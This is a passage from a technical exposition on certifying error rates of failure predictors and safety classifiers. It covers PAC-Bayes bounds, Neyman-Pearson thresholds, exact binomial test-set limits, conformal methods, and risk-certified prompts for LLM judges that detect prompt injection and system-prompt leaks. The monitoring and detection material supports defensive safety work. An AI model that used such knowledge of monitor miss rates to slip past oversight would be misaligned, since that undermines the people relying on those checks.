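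Given $o$, failure is more likely than success exactly when $o$ exceeds $c$, so the predictor with the lowest total error raises an alarm only then. With $c=0$, half of all runs fail, and this predictor has a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 25% each. With $c=0.5$, 28% of runs fail, and the miss rate rises to 44% while the false alarm rate falls to 13%. With $c=1$, 12.5% of runs fail, but no observation makes failure more likely than success, so this predictor never raises an alarm. Its total error is 12.5%, and unlimited data would not reduce it.

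The observation is still informative when $c=1$. A predictor that raises an alarm whenever $o$ exceeds 0.5 catches three quarters of the failures but also raises an alarm in 18% of successful runs. Its total error is 18.75%, so a training procedure that minimises total error would not select it.

### The class-conditional theorem

Farid and colleagues therefore replace total error with a weighted sum of the two rates,

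$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{miss rate} + \lambda\times\text{false alarm rate},$$

where the user picks $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda$ to the share of safe runs gives back the total error. A smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on misses, and $\lambda=0$ leaves only the miss rate.

Each run again counts as one case, and applying a PAC-Bayes bound requires a loss for each run. The input is the environment, such as an obstacle field, in which the robot follows a fixed control policy. The false alarm rate is therefore per run, and a false alarm on one image out of hundreds is enough to count the run as a false alarm.

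A missed failure then incurs a loss of $(1-\lambda)/p_1$ and a false alarm a loss of $\lambda/p_0$, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of failing and successful runs. The average loss is the weighted sum above, since dividing the probability of a missed failure by $p_1$ gives the miss rate. The true shares are unknown, so Farid and colleagues use lower confidence limits, $\underline{p}_1$ and $\underline{p}_0$. Underestimating a share overstates the loss, so the result is conservative.

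These losses can exceed 1, while the standard bound requires losses between 0 and 1. The proof divides them by $C = \lambda/\underline{p}_0 + (1-\lambda)/\underline{p}_1$, applies the McAllester form and multiplies by $C$ again. The weighted error is then at most its value on the sample plus

$$\frac{5}{3}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\underline{p})\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}{n\,\underline{p}}} \;+\; C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

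where $\underline{p}$ is the smaller of the two lower limits. The left-hand term allows for uncertainty about the shares, and the right-hand term is the usual margin multiplied by $C$.

Farid and colleagues remark that a fixed number of examples of the rarer outcome is enough for a bound at a given confidence level. This is true of the left-hand term, where $n\underline{p}$ is roughly the number of such examples, but not of the right-hand term. With $\lambda=0$, $C$ is about $1/p_1$, so for a fixed number of failures the right-hand term grows as failures become rarer.

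The direct method of counting only unsafe cases avoids that problem and always gives a tighter bound when certifying either rate alone. For 10,000 flights with a crash rate of 25.3%, 95% confidence and a KL divergence of zero, the theorem adds about 14.6 percentage points to the miss rate measured on the sample, while the McAllester form applied to the 2,530 crashes adds 3.9. If crashes made up 0.1% of flights, the right-hand term alone would be about 32 times the direct method's margin.

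### Experiments with a drone and a robot arm

For the drone, Farid and colleagues trained a Gaussian prior on 10,000 simulated obstacle fields and trained the posterior on another 10,000 by minimising the bound. They tested a standard setting, with obstacles placed at random, and an "occluded" setting, with extra obstacles hidden behind others. In the occluded setting, the drone flew curved paths that could run into the hidden obstacles, and it crashed in 51.4% of the fields without a failure predictor.

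In the occluded setting, the certified error was 15.4% and the error measured in simulation was 12.5%. The gap was similar in the standard setting, where the figures were 12.8% and 10.1%. Farid and colleagues also varied the weight on misses during training and computed separate bounds on the miss rate and the false alarm rate. They describe these bounds as closely matching the rates measured in 20,000 further fields. But at 95% confidence, the formula above would put each bound on the miss rate at least 14 percentage points above the miss rate on the certification sample.

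In the second task, a robot arm with a camera on its wrist had to lift one of three mugs off a table. A run failed if the arm did not lift the mug or pressed on it too hard. Farid and colleagues tested three versions of the control policy, saved at different stages of training, with high, medium and low success rates. They used 5,000 simulated environments for the prior and 5,000 for the bound. In simulation, the errors of all three predictors were below their bounds.

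They then tested the predictors on real hardware. When a predictor stopped the drone, they repeated the flight without the predictor to find out whether the drone would have crashed.

| Setting | Certified error | Errors on hardware | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard | 12.8% | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 0 of 2 | 1 of 13 |
| Drone, occluded | 15.4% | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 0 of 9 | 2 of 6 |
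| Arm, high success | 8.7% | 2 of 30 (6.7%) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 26 |
| Arm, medium success | 13.0% | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 1 of 7 | 3 of 23 |
| Arm, low success | 14.2% | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 1 of 12 | 3 of 18 |

In the medium setting, the error rate on hardware was slightly above the bound. Farid and colleagues suggest this could be due to the small number of trials or to differences between simulated and real camera images. The small number of trials is enough to explain it, because a predictor with the 10.1% error measured in simulation would make four or more mistakes in 30 independent trials about 36% of the time.

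For the same reason, the other four results only weakly support the bounds. No crash went undetected in the drone trials, but the standard setting had only two crashes. Zero misses in two crashes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as 78%, and zero misses in nine crashes with a rate as high as 28%. The simulated tests are much stronger evidence, but only about simulated environments.

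The best of these policies succeeded only about 88% of the time. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to get meaningful guarantees for a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time, because failures would be rare in the data.

### Capping one error and minimising the other

Choosing the weight $\lambda$ requires deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed danger. Neyman–Pearson classification avoids this decision. The user sets a cap $\alpha$ on one of the two error rates, and the learning procedure looks for the classifier that minimizes the other. The method is named after the Neyman–Pearson lemma in hypothesis testing, which shows that if we know the distributions of safe and unsafe cases, the best rule flags a case when the ratio of its probability under the unsafe distribution to its probability under the safe one exceeds some threshold.

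In practice we have only samples. Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel published the first theory for this situation in 2002, and Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, improved on it. They cap the false alarm rate but note that the two classes can be swapped. With a cap on misses, the rule is to choose the classifier with the fewest false alarms among those in the hypothesis class whose miss rate on the sample is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon_1/2$.

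Suppose that, for every classifier in the class, the miss rate measured on the sample is within $\varepsilon_1/2$ of the true one and the measured false alarm rate is within $\varepsilon_0/2$ of the true one. The chosen classifier then has a true miss rate of at most $\alpha+\varepsilon_1$. Compare it with the classifier that has the lowest true false alarm rate among those with a true miss rate of at most $\alpha$. That classifier has a measured miss rate of at most $\alpha+\varepsilon_1/2$, so the rule could have chosen it. The chosen classifier had no more false alarms on the sample, so its true false alarm rate is higher by at most $\varepsilon_0$.

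Scott and Nowak obtain the tolerances from a VC bound. For a class with VC dimension $d$,

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{128\left(d\ln n_j + \ln\frac{8}{\delta_j}\right)}{n_j}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of unsafe and safe cases. The two guarantees hold together with probability at least $1-\delta_0-\delta_1$. Cannon and colleagues had used fixed tolerances, and when the class counts were random, their bound held only for samples above a size that depended on the unknown share of unsafe cases. Scott and Nowak let each tolerance depend on the number of cases that actually turned up in its class, so they never need that share.

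The choice of bound makes a large difference to the sample size. Scott and Nowak consider a class with VC dimension $d=1$, equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, tolerances of 20 percentage points and 80% confidence. The older bound requires 2,887,079 cases, and their VC bound requires 97,104. If the class is a finite list of 65,536 classifiers, a union bound reduces the number to 1,409. Their VC bound still requires about 48,600 unsafe cases. If only 0.1% of cases are unsafe, finding that many would mean labelling nearly 49 million randomly sampled cases.

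Scott and Nowak also explain when a cap is easier to set than a weight. The operators of a network intrusion detector can cap the false alarm rate so that the detector flags as many events as their staff can inspect. The same reasoning applies to a language-model monitor that refers cases to human reviewers.

Later work has extended this theory. *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2024) studies hypothesis classes with finite VC dimension and lets the capped error rate exceed its limit by an amount that depends on the number of samples from the data class it is measured on. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) covers changes in the distributions of both data classes.

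### Setting the alarm threshold from held-out cases

Most classifiers compute a danger score and compare it with a threshold, so a simpler way to limit misses is to adjust the threshold. Setting it so that the classifier misses 5% of the dangerous cases in a labelled sample does not reliably keep the miss rate on new data to 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had miss rates of 5% or less. Cross-validation, which averages the miss rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

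Their own algorithm works with any scoring method. Applied to missed dangers, it has three steps:

1. Train the scoring function on all the safe cases and half of the unsafe ones.
2. Score the other $n_1$ unsafe cases and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, so that the classifier misses the $k-1$ unsafe cases below it.

The true miss rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if fewer than $k$ of the held-out scores fall in the lowest $\alpha$ of the distribution of scores for unsafe cases. Each score falls there with probability $\alpha$, independently of the rest, so

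$$P(\text{miss rate} > \alpha) \le \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n_1}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n_1-j}.$$

The algorithm picks the largest $k$ for which this sum is at most $\delta$. With 1,000 held-out unsafe cases and both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 5%, the threshold may miss up to 38 of them, compared with 50 if the observed miss rate only had to be at most 5%. At these settings, the method requires at least 59 unsafe cases, and with exactly 59 the classifier must catch all of them. The formula contains no VC dimension or KL divergence because the held-out cases were not used to train the scoring function.

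Tong and colleagues applied the method to data on state-led mass killings, in which only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded the start of a killing. A model that always predicted "no killing" would have an error rate of 0.9%. They concluded that 20% would be a reasonable cap on the miss rate, at 90% confidence, if political scientists wanted a false alarm rate of at most 40%.

The cap on missed dangers holds even if the scoring function is useless, but the false alarm rate may then be close to 100%. Tong and colleagues point out that no one can guarantee a near-optimal false alarm rate without assumptions about the data. They do show how to bound that rate afterwards by setting aside some safe cases as well.

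Language-model monitoring has recently adopted this approach. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) sets a monitor's threshold to the most permissive value that still keeps missed detections below a chosen level, either on average or with high probability. It reports that, to its authors' knowledge, no existing language-model monitor guaranteed a limit on the missed-detection rate. For instance, the e-valuator, which uses sequential hypothesis tests, controls only false alarms. In tests on factual errors, a strict limit on missed detections led to a high false alarm rate, especially for Claude, which made fewer errors than Mistral. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) likewise treats the miss rate on malicious inputs as the risk to control, and it measures usefulness separately by the share of benign inputs that pass.

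### Bounding several kinds of error at once

The relative cost of different mistakes may change after a team has trained and certified a classifier. In 2024, Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj, in *Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound*, derived a bound that covers every weighting at once. The user divides all possible outcomes into $M$ types, for example "correct", "miss" and "false alarm". The kl bound for total error compares two biased coins, and theirs compares two biased dice with $M$ sides. If $r_j$ is the fraction of the sample with outcome $j$ and $R_j$ the true probability, both averaged over the posterior, then

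$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j\ln\frac{r_j}{R_j} \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{\xi}{\delta}}{n}.$$

Here $\xi$ depends on $n$ and $M$ and replaces the $2\sqrt n$ of the two-outcome bound. With 10,000 cases, going from two outcomes to three adds about 3.9 nats to the numerator. To bound a weighted error, the team uses a computer to find the probabilities $R_j$ that maximize the weighted sum while satisfying the inequality. If priorities change, the team can repeat the search with new weights without retraining the classifier or loosening the guarantee.

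Adams and colleagues tested the bound on two-class versions of MNIST and of HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, with one type of error counting three times as much as the other. The certified weighted errors were 0.264 for MNIST and 0.838 for HAM10000, out of a maximum of 3. Both are non-vacuous, but the HAM10000 figure is worse than a classifier could guarantee by ignoring the image. Always giving whichever answer has the lower weighted error produces a weighted error of at most 0.75, whatever the class balance.

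They also compared their bound with separate bounds on each type of outcome, combined by a union bound. Their bound left a smaller range of possible error probabilities on MNIST and a slightly larger one on HAM10000.

With the three outcomes above, the bound limits how often a case is both unsafe and missed, which is always rare when danger is rare. Getting the miss rate takes four outcomes, with "correct" split into dangers caught and safe cases passed. The left-hand side of the inequality then breaks up into nonnegative parts, one of which is the kl divergence for the miss rate multiplied by $n_1/n$. That part cannot exceed the right-hand side, so

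$$\mathrm{kl}(\text{miss rate on sample}\,\|\,\text{true miss rate}) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{\xi}{\delta}}{n_1}.$$

This bound is the same as the one from counting only the unsafe cases, but with a larger logarithm. For a classifier that only separates safe from unsafe, bounding the rates of missed dangers and false alarms directly already limits every weighting of the two. The multi-error bound is more useful for a judge that sorts content into many categories of harm, where some confusions matter much more than others.

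## Is a held-out test set a better certificate?

A team can also certify a trained classifier by setting labelled cases aside before training and counting its errors on them. Because the classifier is trained without those cases, the bound for a single fixed classifier applies, and the team needs no hypothesis class, prior or description length. If the team can spare a few hundred cases, this usually gives a tighter certificate than PAC-Bayes.

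### The exact binomial bound

Hoeffding's inequality is an approximation that we can do without here. If a classifier has true error $R$, the number of errors it makes on $n$ independent cases follows a binomial distribution, and a computer can evaluate that distribution directly. Clopper and Pearson did so in 1934. If the classifier makes $k$ errors, their upper limit is

$$\bar p = \max\left\{p : \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} \ge \delta\right\},$$

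the largest true error that would still produce $k$ or fewer errors with probability at least $\delta$. If $R$ is above this limit, the observed count lies so far down in the binomial distribution for $R$ that counts as low as it have a total probability below $\delta$. Such a count therefore turns up in at most a share $\delta$ of samples, and in all other samples the limit is true.

The earlier judge made 60 errors on 1,000 labelled pairs, with $\delta=0.05$. If its true error were 7%, it would make 60 or fewer errors about 12% of the time, so 7% remains plausible. At 8%, the probability is only about 1%. The probability equals $\delta$ at a true error of 7.4%, so the certificate is 7.4%. On the same data, Hoeffding's inequality gave 9.9%, and the Chernoff bound, which inverts the binary KL divergence with $\ln(1/\delta)/n$ on the right-hand side, gives 8.0%. The exact limit is the $1-\delta$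 quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$, so it can be computed in one line of code.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this bound "essentially, perfectly tight", because it fails in almost exactly a fraction $\delta$ of samples when the classifier's true error is not very small. He recommends it over the common practice of reporting the measured error plus or minus two standard deviations, which treats the error count as Gaussian. That approximation is poor when errors are rare. For example, a classifier with no test errors gets an interval of zero width, as if its true error were known to be zero.

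The same formula works for the miss rate if we count only unsafe cases. With 10 misses among 100 unsafe cases, the exact limit is 16.4%, compared with 22.2% from Hoeffding's inequality.

Held-out cases can also certify a classifier's stated confidence. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, sort predictions into $K$ groups by confidence and compute an exact interval for each group's accuracy, with failure probability $\delta/K$. One of their applications is a robot that keeps acting only while its confidence that the next action is safe stays above a threshold. Another pairs a fast classifier with a slower, more accurate one that runs only when the fast one's confidence is below a threshold. Their method sets this threshold so that the pair's error exceeds the slow classifier's by no more than a chosen amount. A company that screens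 all traffic with a fast probe and sends doubtful cases to a large judge could use the same calculation.

### Direct comparisons with PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes ought to do best on very small datasets, where holding out each case seriously reduces the data left for training. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 30 to 60 cases on artificial one-dimensional tasks. It used meta-learning to tune the prior, the learning algorithm and even the form of the PAC-Bayes bound to make the certificates as tight as possible. The resulting PAC-Bayes certificates were competitive with the Chernoff test-set bound but looser than the exact binomial one.

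They also proved that part of this gap comes from the usual method of proof. Most PAC-Bayes bounds are special cases of one general theorem. On average over datasets, no bound from that theorem can be tighter than the inverted form without its $\ln(2\sqrt{n})$ term. When the KL divergence is zero, this limiting bound is the Chernoff bound, which is still looser than the exact one. For 3 errors in 30 cases, for example, the exact limit is 23.9%, the Chernoff bound is 28.2%, and the standard inverted PAC-Bayes bound is 36.1% even with no complexity penalty.

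Test-set bounds were also tighter on somewhat larger datasets. Foong and colleagues report that Langford found this with about 145 cases, and that Dziugaite and colleagues said the same of neural networks in 2021.

Lamb and colleagues compared the two approaches for safety judges. They held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data, computed a Chernoff bound on the held-out part, and set it against the PAC-Bayes certificate from the full training set. With little data held out, PAC-Bayes was tighter on every benchmark, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became tighter than the PAC-Bayes certificate at around 10% held out on those two benchmarks and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two stayed within three points of each other.

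The large advantages of PAC-Bayes over a held-out test therefore come from tiny test sets. Holding out 1% of Egida's 792 cases leaves eight for testing. The PAC-Bayes certificates on Egida did not beat a judge that always answers "safe", so neither method certifies anything useful at that size. Holding out 10% gives 79 test cases. If a judge errs on 11 of them, the Chernoff bound is about 25% and the exact bound about 22%. At the same error rate, the 80-bit update certified on all 792 cases had a bound of 32%.

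This comparison still leaves out a test set's main advantage, which is that the team can certify its most accurate judge instead of its most compressible one. The Egida error rates that Lamb and colleagues report are all multiples of 1/196, which suggests a test set of 196 cases. The standard LoRA judges made 17 to 22 errors on it. Each figure is the best of six settings, so a fair certificate uses $\delta/6$. The exact upper limits on error are then about 15% to 18%, well below the 33% to 36% error of always answering "safe". The PAC-Bayes certificate for the same judges was 100%. Adding the 196 cases to the PAC-Bayes sample would lower the bound for the 80-bit update only from 32% to about 30%.

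### What a training-set bound adds

A team that certifies on its training data can train on every labelled case. The benefit depends on how much the extra cases improve the classifier, which may be little if it already works well before fine-tuning. In one experiment with the smaller Llama Guard, Lamb and colleagues chose among nine compressed updates in two ways. They either trained on all the data and chose the update with the tightest PAC-Bayes certificate, or trained on 90% and chose the one with the fewest errors on the other 10%. Average test error over the four benchmarks was 21.7% when they chose by certificate and 20.9% when they chose by held-out errors, so holding out a tenth of the data did not visibly increase the error.

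The same experiment tests the PAC-Bayes certificate as a rule for choosing simple classifiers. On Egida, this rule led to a shorter update than selecting on held-out cases did. The certificate fell from 57% to 39%, as expected from a rule that selects for tight certificates, but the judge's test error rose from 16.8% to 20.4%.

Lamb and colleagues object that a held-out bound depends only on the number of errors and the number of cases. A thousand-bit update and a million-bit update with the same held-out error get the same certificate, so the bound doesn't explain why either of them generalises. This is a fair objection for a researcher who wants to know which kinds of fine-tuning generalise. That researcher needs something like a PAC-Bayes bound, which links low error on new cases to a property of the classifier that can be measured and designed for. But a team that only needs to know how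 often its judge will be wrong can ignore the description length, because equal held-out error is equal evidence that two judges are reliable.

A training-set bound also remains valid however often the team looks at the training data, whereas the simple formula for a held-out set is valid only the first time the team uses that set.

### What happens when a test set is reused

A team that compares several judges on the same held-out cases and keeps the best has to adjust the error limit for that choice. If it fixed the candidates beforehand, the union bound is enough, with a failure probability of $\delta/N$ for each of $N$ candidates (a Bonferroni correction). For 60 errors in 1,000 cases, the exact upper limit on the error rate rises modestly, from 7.4% with one candidate to 8.4% with 20 and 9.4% with 1,000. Candidates that the team discards using other data don't count toward $N$.

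*Learn then Test* (2021) turned this correction into a general method. The team lists possible settings of a trained system, such as thresholds or prompts, and for each one tests the hypothesis that its error rate exceeds the allowed limit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the settings for which the corrected tests reject this hypothesis are within the limit, so the team may deploy whichever it finds most useful. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that this guarantee does not depend on how well the original model fits or on the distribution of the data.

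When the settings have a natural order, the team can avoid the correction. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tests thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive, each at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. This procedure can certify a threshold that breaks the limit only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

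Neither approach covers a team that writes new candidates in response to test results. Suppose it tests 20 prompts on the same 1,000 cases, writing each one after seeing the previous result. A different sample could have produced different results and led the team to write different prompts, so the union bound has to include every prompt the team might have tested. If each test can return one of $v$ answers, there are up to $1+v+\dots+v^{19}$ such prompts. When each test returns the exact error count, $v$ is 1,001 and the Hoeffding margin is 25.9 percentage points. When it returns only pass or fail, $v$ is 2 and the margin is 9.2 points. For 20 prompts written in advance, the margin is 5.5 points. A test set can therefore be reused more times if each use returns less information. Dwork and colleagues built on this idea in 2015 with their "reusable holdout".

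### Certifying a judge's system prompt

In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues apply both kinds of correction to a judge made up of a general-purpose model and a system prompt. The judge answers only "block" or "allow". Many hosted models do not expose the probabilities behind such answers, so the team has no threshold to adjust and can change only the prompt. They aim to let through as many benign inputs as possible while keeping the miss rate on attacks at or below a limit $\alpha$.

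Their first method, CPS, works with a fixed pool:

1. An automatic prompt optimiser writes 20 prompts from different random subsets of the training data.
2. For each prompt, CPS computes the exact binomial limit on the miss rate from attacks in a separate certification set, with failure probability $\delta/20$.
3. Among the prompts whose limit is at most $\alpha$, it picks the one that lets through the most benign certification cases. If no prompt qualifies, it returns nothing.

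The prompt optimiser can try any number of prompts because it never sees the certification set. With $\delta=0.10$ and $\alpha=10\%$, a prompt may miss at most 67 of the 903 certification attacks in BIPIA, the largest dataset, and at most 5 of the 149 in Deepset.

If none of the 20 prompts is good enough, CPS cannot produce a better one. The second method, CRISP, therefore rewrites prompts during the search. In each of 20 rounds, a language model revises the best certified prompt so that it blocks fewer benign inputs, and the most promising uncertified prompt so that it misses fewer attacks. The examples it works from all come from the training data. CRISP consults the certification attacks only through a procedure called Guess-and-Check:

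1. It computes a limit on the new prompt's miss rate from the training attacks. If this exceeds $\alpha$, it rejects the prompt without using the certification set.
2. Otherwise it computes the limit from the certification attacks. If the training limit is the higher of the two, it releases the training limit, and the search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. If the check fails, it releases a rounded version of the miss rate on the certification attacks plus a margin.

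After $i$ checks, $f$ of which failed, the next check gets a failure probability of

$$\beta = \frac{\delta\,c_i\,c_f}{\nu}, \qquad c_j = \frac{6}{\pi^2(j+1)^2},$$

where $\nu$ counts the possible positions of the failures and the rounded values that Guess-and-Check could have released. For a given training set and given random choices by the rewriter, the results of earlier checks completely determine the next prompt. One can therefore imagine the full tree of prompts that CRISP might ever test before anyone looks at the certification attacks. The probabilities $\beta$ add up to at most $\delta$ over this tree, so the union bound applies. Successful checks are cheap because they do not create new branches. After 39 successes and no failures, the 40th check costs as much as a fixed list of about 4,300 prompts.

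For both methods, Jawad and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta-\delta_U$, the chosen prompt has a true miss rate of at most $\alpha$ and a benign pass rate within

$$\varepsilon_U = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K/\delta_U)}{b}}$$

of the best certified prompt. Here $b$ is the number of benign certification cases, and $K$ is 20 for CPS and 41 for CRISP. (Returning no prompt counts as a success.) The promise about benign inputs is weak. For CRISP on BIPIA, with 897 benign cases and $\delta_U=0.05$, the allowance is about 13 percentage points.

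The experiments cover four datasets. BIPIA contains documents with hidden instructions, and Deepset contains direct attempts to manipulate a model. The other two test whether a judge detects that a reply leaks a confidential system prompt or discloses private data. The table gives results on separate test data for gpt-5.4-mini, the judge that Jawad and colleagues used on all four datasets. Each cell shows the share of attacks missed, followed by the share of benign inputs allowed.

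| Dataset | Limit on miss rate | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 10% | no prompt | 1% / 78% |
| BIPIA | 20% | no prompt | 14% / 85% |
| BIPIA | 30% | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% |
| Deepset | 10% | no prompt | 4% / 94% |
| Deepset | 20% | 9% / 99% | 5% / 99% |
| Deepset | 30% | 15% / 100% | 9% / 100% |
| System-prompt leaks | 30% | 21% / 78% | 8% / 60% |
| Private data | 30% | 15% / 97% | 22% / 96% |

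Every certified prompt stayed within its limit, including those for an older judge, gpt-4o-mini. The unoptimised starting prompt missed 38% of attacks on BIPIA and 52% of private-data disclosures. Across both judges, CPS found no certifiable prompt in four of twelve prompt-injection settings, while CRISP always found one. In a longer run on BIPIA with a 20% limit, CRISP found a certified prompt after a single rewrite, and the selected prompt stopped changing after ten rounds.

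Jawad and colleagues tested the guarantee more thoroughly by splitting BIPIA at random 50 times and running CRISP on each split. With the miss rate limited to 20%, CRISP found a prompt in 49 splits, and none of those prompts exceeded the limit on test data. With a 30% limit, all 50 prompts stayed within it. The miss rates averaged 9% and 15%, respectively, so the method is cautious and probably blocks more benign inputs than the limits require. The 50 splits draw on the same pool of attacks, so they are weaker evidence than 50 fresh samples would be.

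Small datasets severely restrict how many prompts CRISP can check. Deepset has only 58 training attacks, and once $\beta$ has shrunk far enough, even a prompt that catches all of them gets a training limit above 10%. By the formula above, CRISP can check at most four prompts on Deepset before this happens.

The certified prompts are also not clearly better than existing tools. PIGuard, a small model trained to detect prompt injection, missed 15% of BIPIA attacks and allowed 86% of benign inputs, almost the same as CRISP with a 20% limit. PIGuard is a fixed classifier, so the exact binomial bound covers it too, although Jawad and colleagues count the guarantee as an extra advantage of their prompts. A team that had chosen PIGuard beforehand could use its misses on the 294 test attacks to certify a miss rate of at most about 18% at the same 90% confidence. Prompt search is more useful when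 no trained detector exists for a policy, since the team can rerun it with a new policy and new labelled cases.

### Conformal guarantees and high-probability certificates

Conformal prediction also uses held-out cases, but its standard guarantee holds only on average over samples. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use it to limit false alarms from language models that screen email for phishing and spam. They score $n$ legitimate emails and compare each new email with them. The new email gets the value

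$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of legitimate emails with an equal or higher score})}{n+1},$$

and the system flags it if $p\le\alpha$. A new legitimate email is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ legitimate emails, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$.

The false alarm rate for any one calibration sample may exceed $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1\%$, 100 calibration emails and no tied scores, the true rate exceeds 1% for about 37% of samples. With 2,000 emails, the figure is about 47%, though the excess is usually much smaller. For a 95% certificate, the team can use the threshold rule of Tong and colleagues with the two classes swapped. Given 2,000 emails, the system would flag only emails that score above the 13th-highest legitimate one, instead of the 20th-highest. With 100 emails, even the highest legitimate score is too low to serve as the threshold.

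Bista and colleagues calibrated three models on 2,000 legitimate emails, aiming for a false alarm rate of 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a false alarm rate of 4.0% with a threshold from ordinary validation data and 0.8% with the conformal threshold, but the conformal threshold also reduced the share of malicious emails it caught from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, that share fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which Bista and colleagues consider too low to deploy. The two models returned only 11 and 10 different scores, so few thresholds were available, and the next stricter one could be far too strict. Averaging three randomised GPT-4o runs produced 105 different scores and raised the share caught to 73.2%. Coarse scores may also explain why the ordinary threshold gave Claude so many false alarms. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for chance alone to turn a 1% rate into 4%, so the way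 the procedure handled tied scores is a likelier cause.

Methods called "conformal" can provide different guarantees. Conformal risk control originally referred to limits on an average loss, but Kotte uses the name for a method whose guarantee holds with high probability over the calibration sample. He studies language models that extract data or answer questions and may decline to answer when unsure. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 at strict targets, and the best of three bounds certified 80.

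The main obstacle was the models' error rates. Suppose a model errs on a share $\mu$ of all cases and the target for the cases it answers is a lower rate $\alpha$. If it answers a share $q$, its errors are at most $\alpha q$ on those plus $1-q$ on the rest, even if it would have been wrong on every case it declined. So $\mu \le \alpha q + 1 - q$, and it must decline at least

$$1-q \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

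of all cases. By this formula, a judge with a true error of 14% has to refer at least 4.4% of its cases to a human to reach 10% on the rest. A judge whose confidence scores are poor at picking out its own mistakes has to refer more.

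## How many examples does it take to certify a very rare failure?

When a classifier makes no errors on its test cases, the exact binomial limit has a simple form. A classifier with miss rate $p$ catches all of $n$ independent unsafe cases with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$\bar p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

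If a classifier chosen in advance misses none of $n$ independent test examples, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single miss raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

| Miss rate to certify | Unsafe cases needed, no misses | Unsafe cases needed, one miss | Cases to label if 0.1% are unsafe, no misses | Expected misses per million unsafe cases |
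|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 299,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | 30 million | 100 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 3 billion | 1 |

To pass reliably, a classifier must also have a true miss rate far below the target. If its miss rate is half the target, it passes the no-miss test only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, its miss rate must be about 58 times lower than the target. Certifying on the training data takes even more examples. By the union bound, a classifier whose description has a fixed length of 80 bits would need about 58 million unsafe cases, with no misses, to certify a miss rate of one in a million.

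### How a small rate accumulates

Over $N$ independent unsafe cases, the chance of at least one miss is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

A classifier that misses one in a million unsafe cases and receives a million of them a day has a 63% chance of at least one miss on any given day and a 99.9% chance within a week. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for harmful outputs. A model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produces one harmful output a day on average.

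A test of $n$ cases therefore gives little assurance about a deployment that handles many more than $n$. After $n$ cases with no misses, the certificate still allows an average of three misses in the next $n$. The independence assumption also fails if misses come in bursts, as when one jailbreak gets past the classifier and a thousand people copy it.

### The argument about ultra-reliable software

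Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and other safety-critical software long before language models existed. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recall that the discussions that led to their best-known paper began with requirements for a failure probability below $10^{-9}$ per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

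Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that ultrahigh dependability requirements often lie near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the rate at which debugging removes faults, still require excessive testing.

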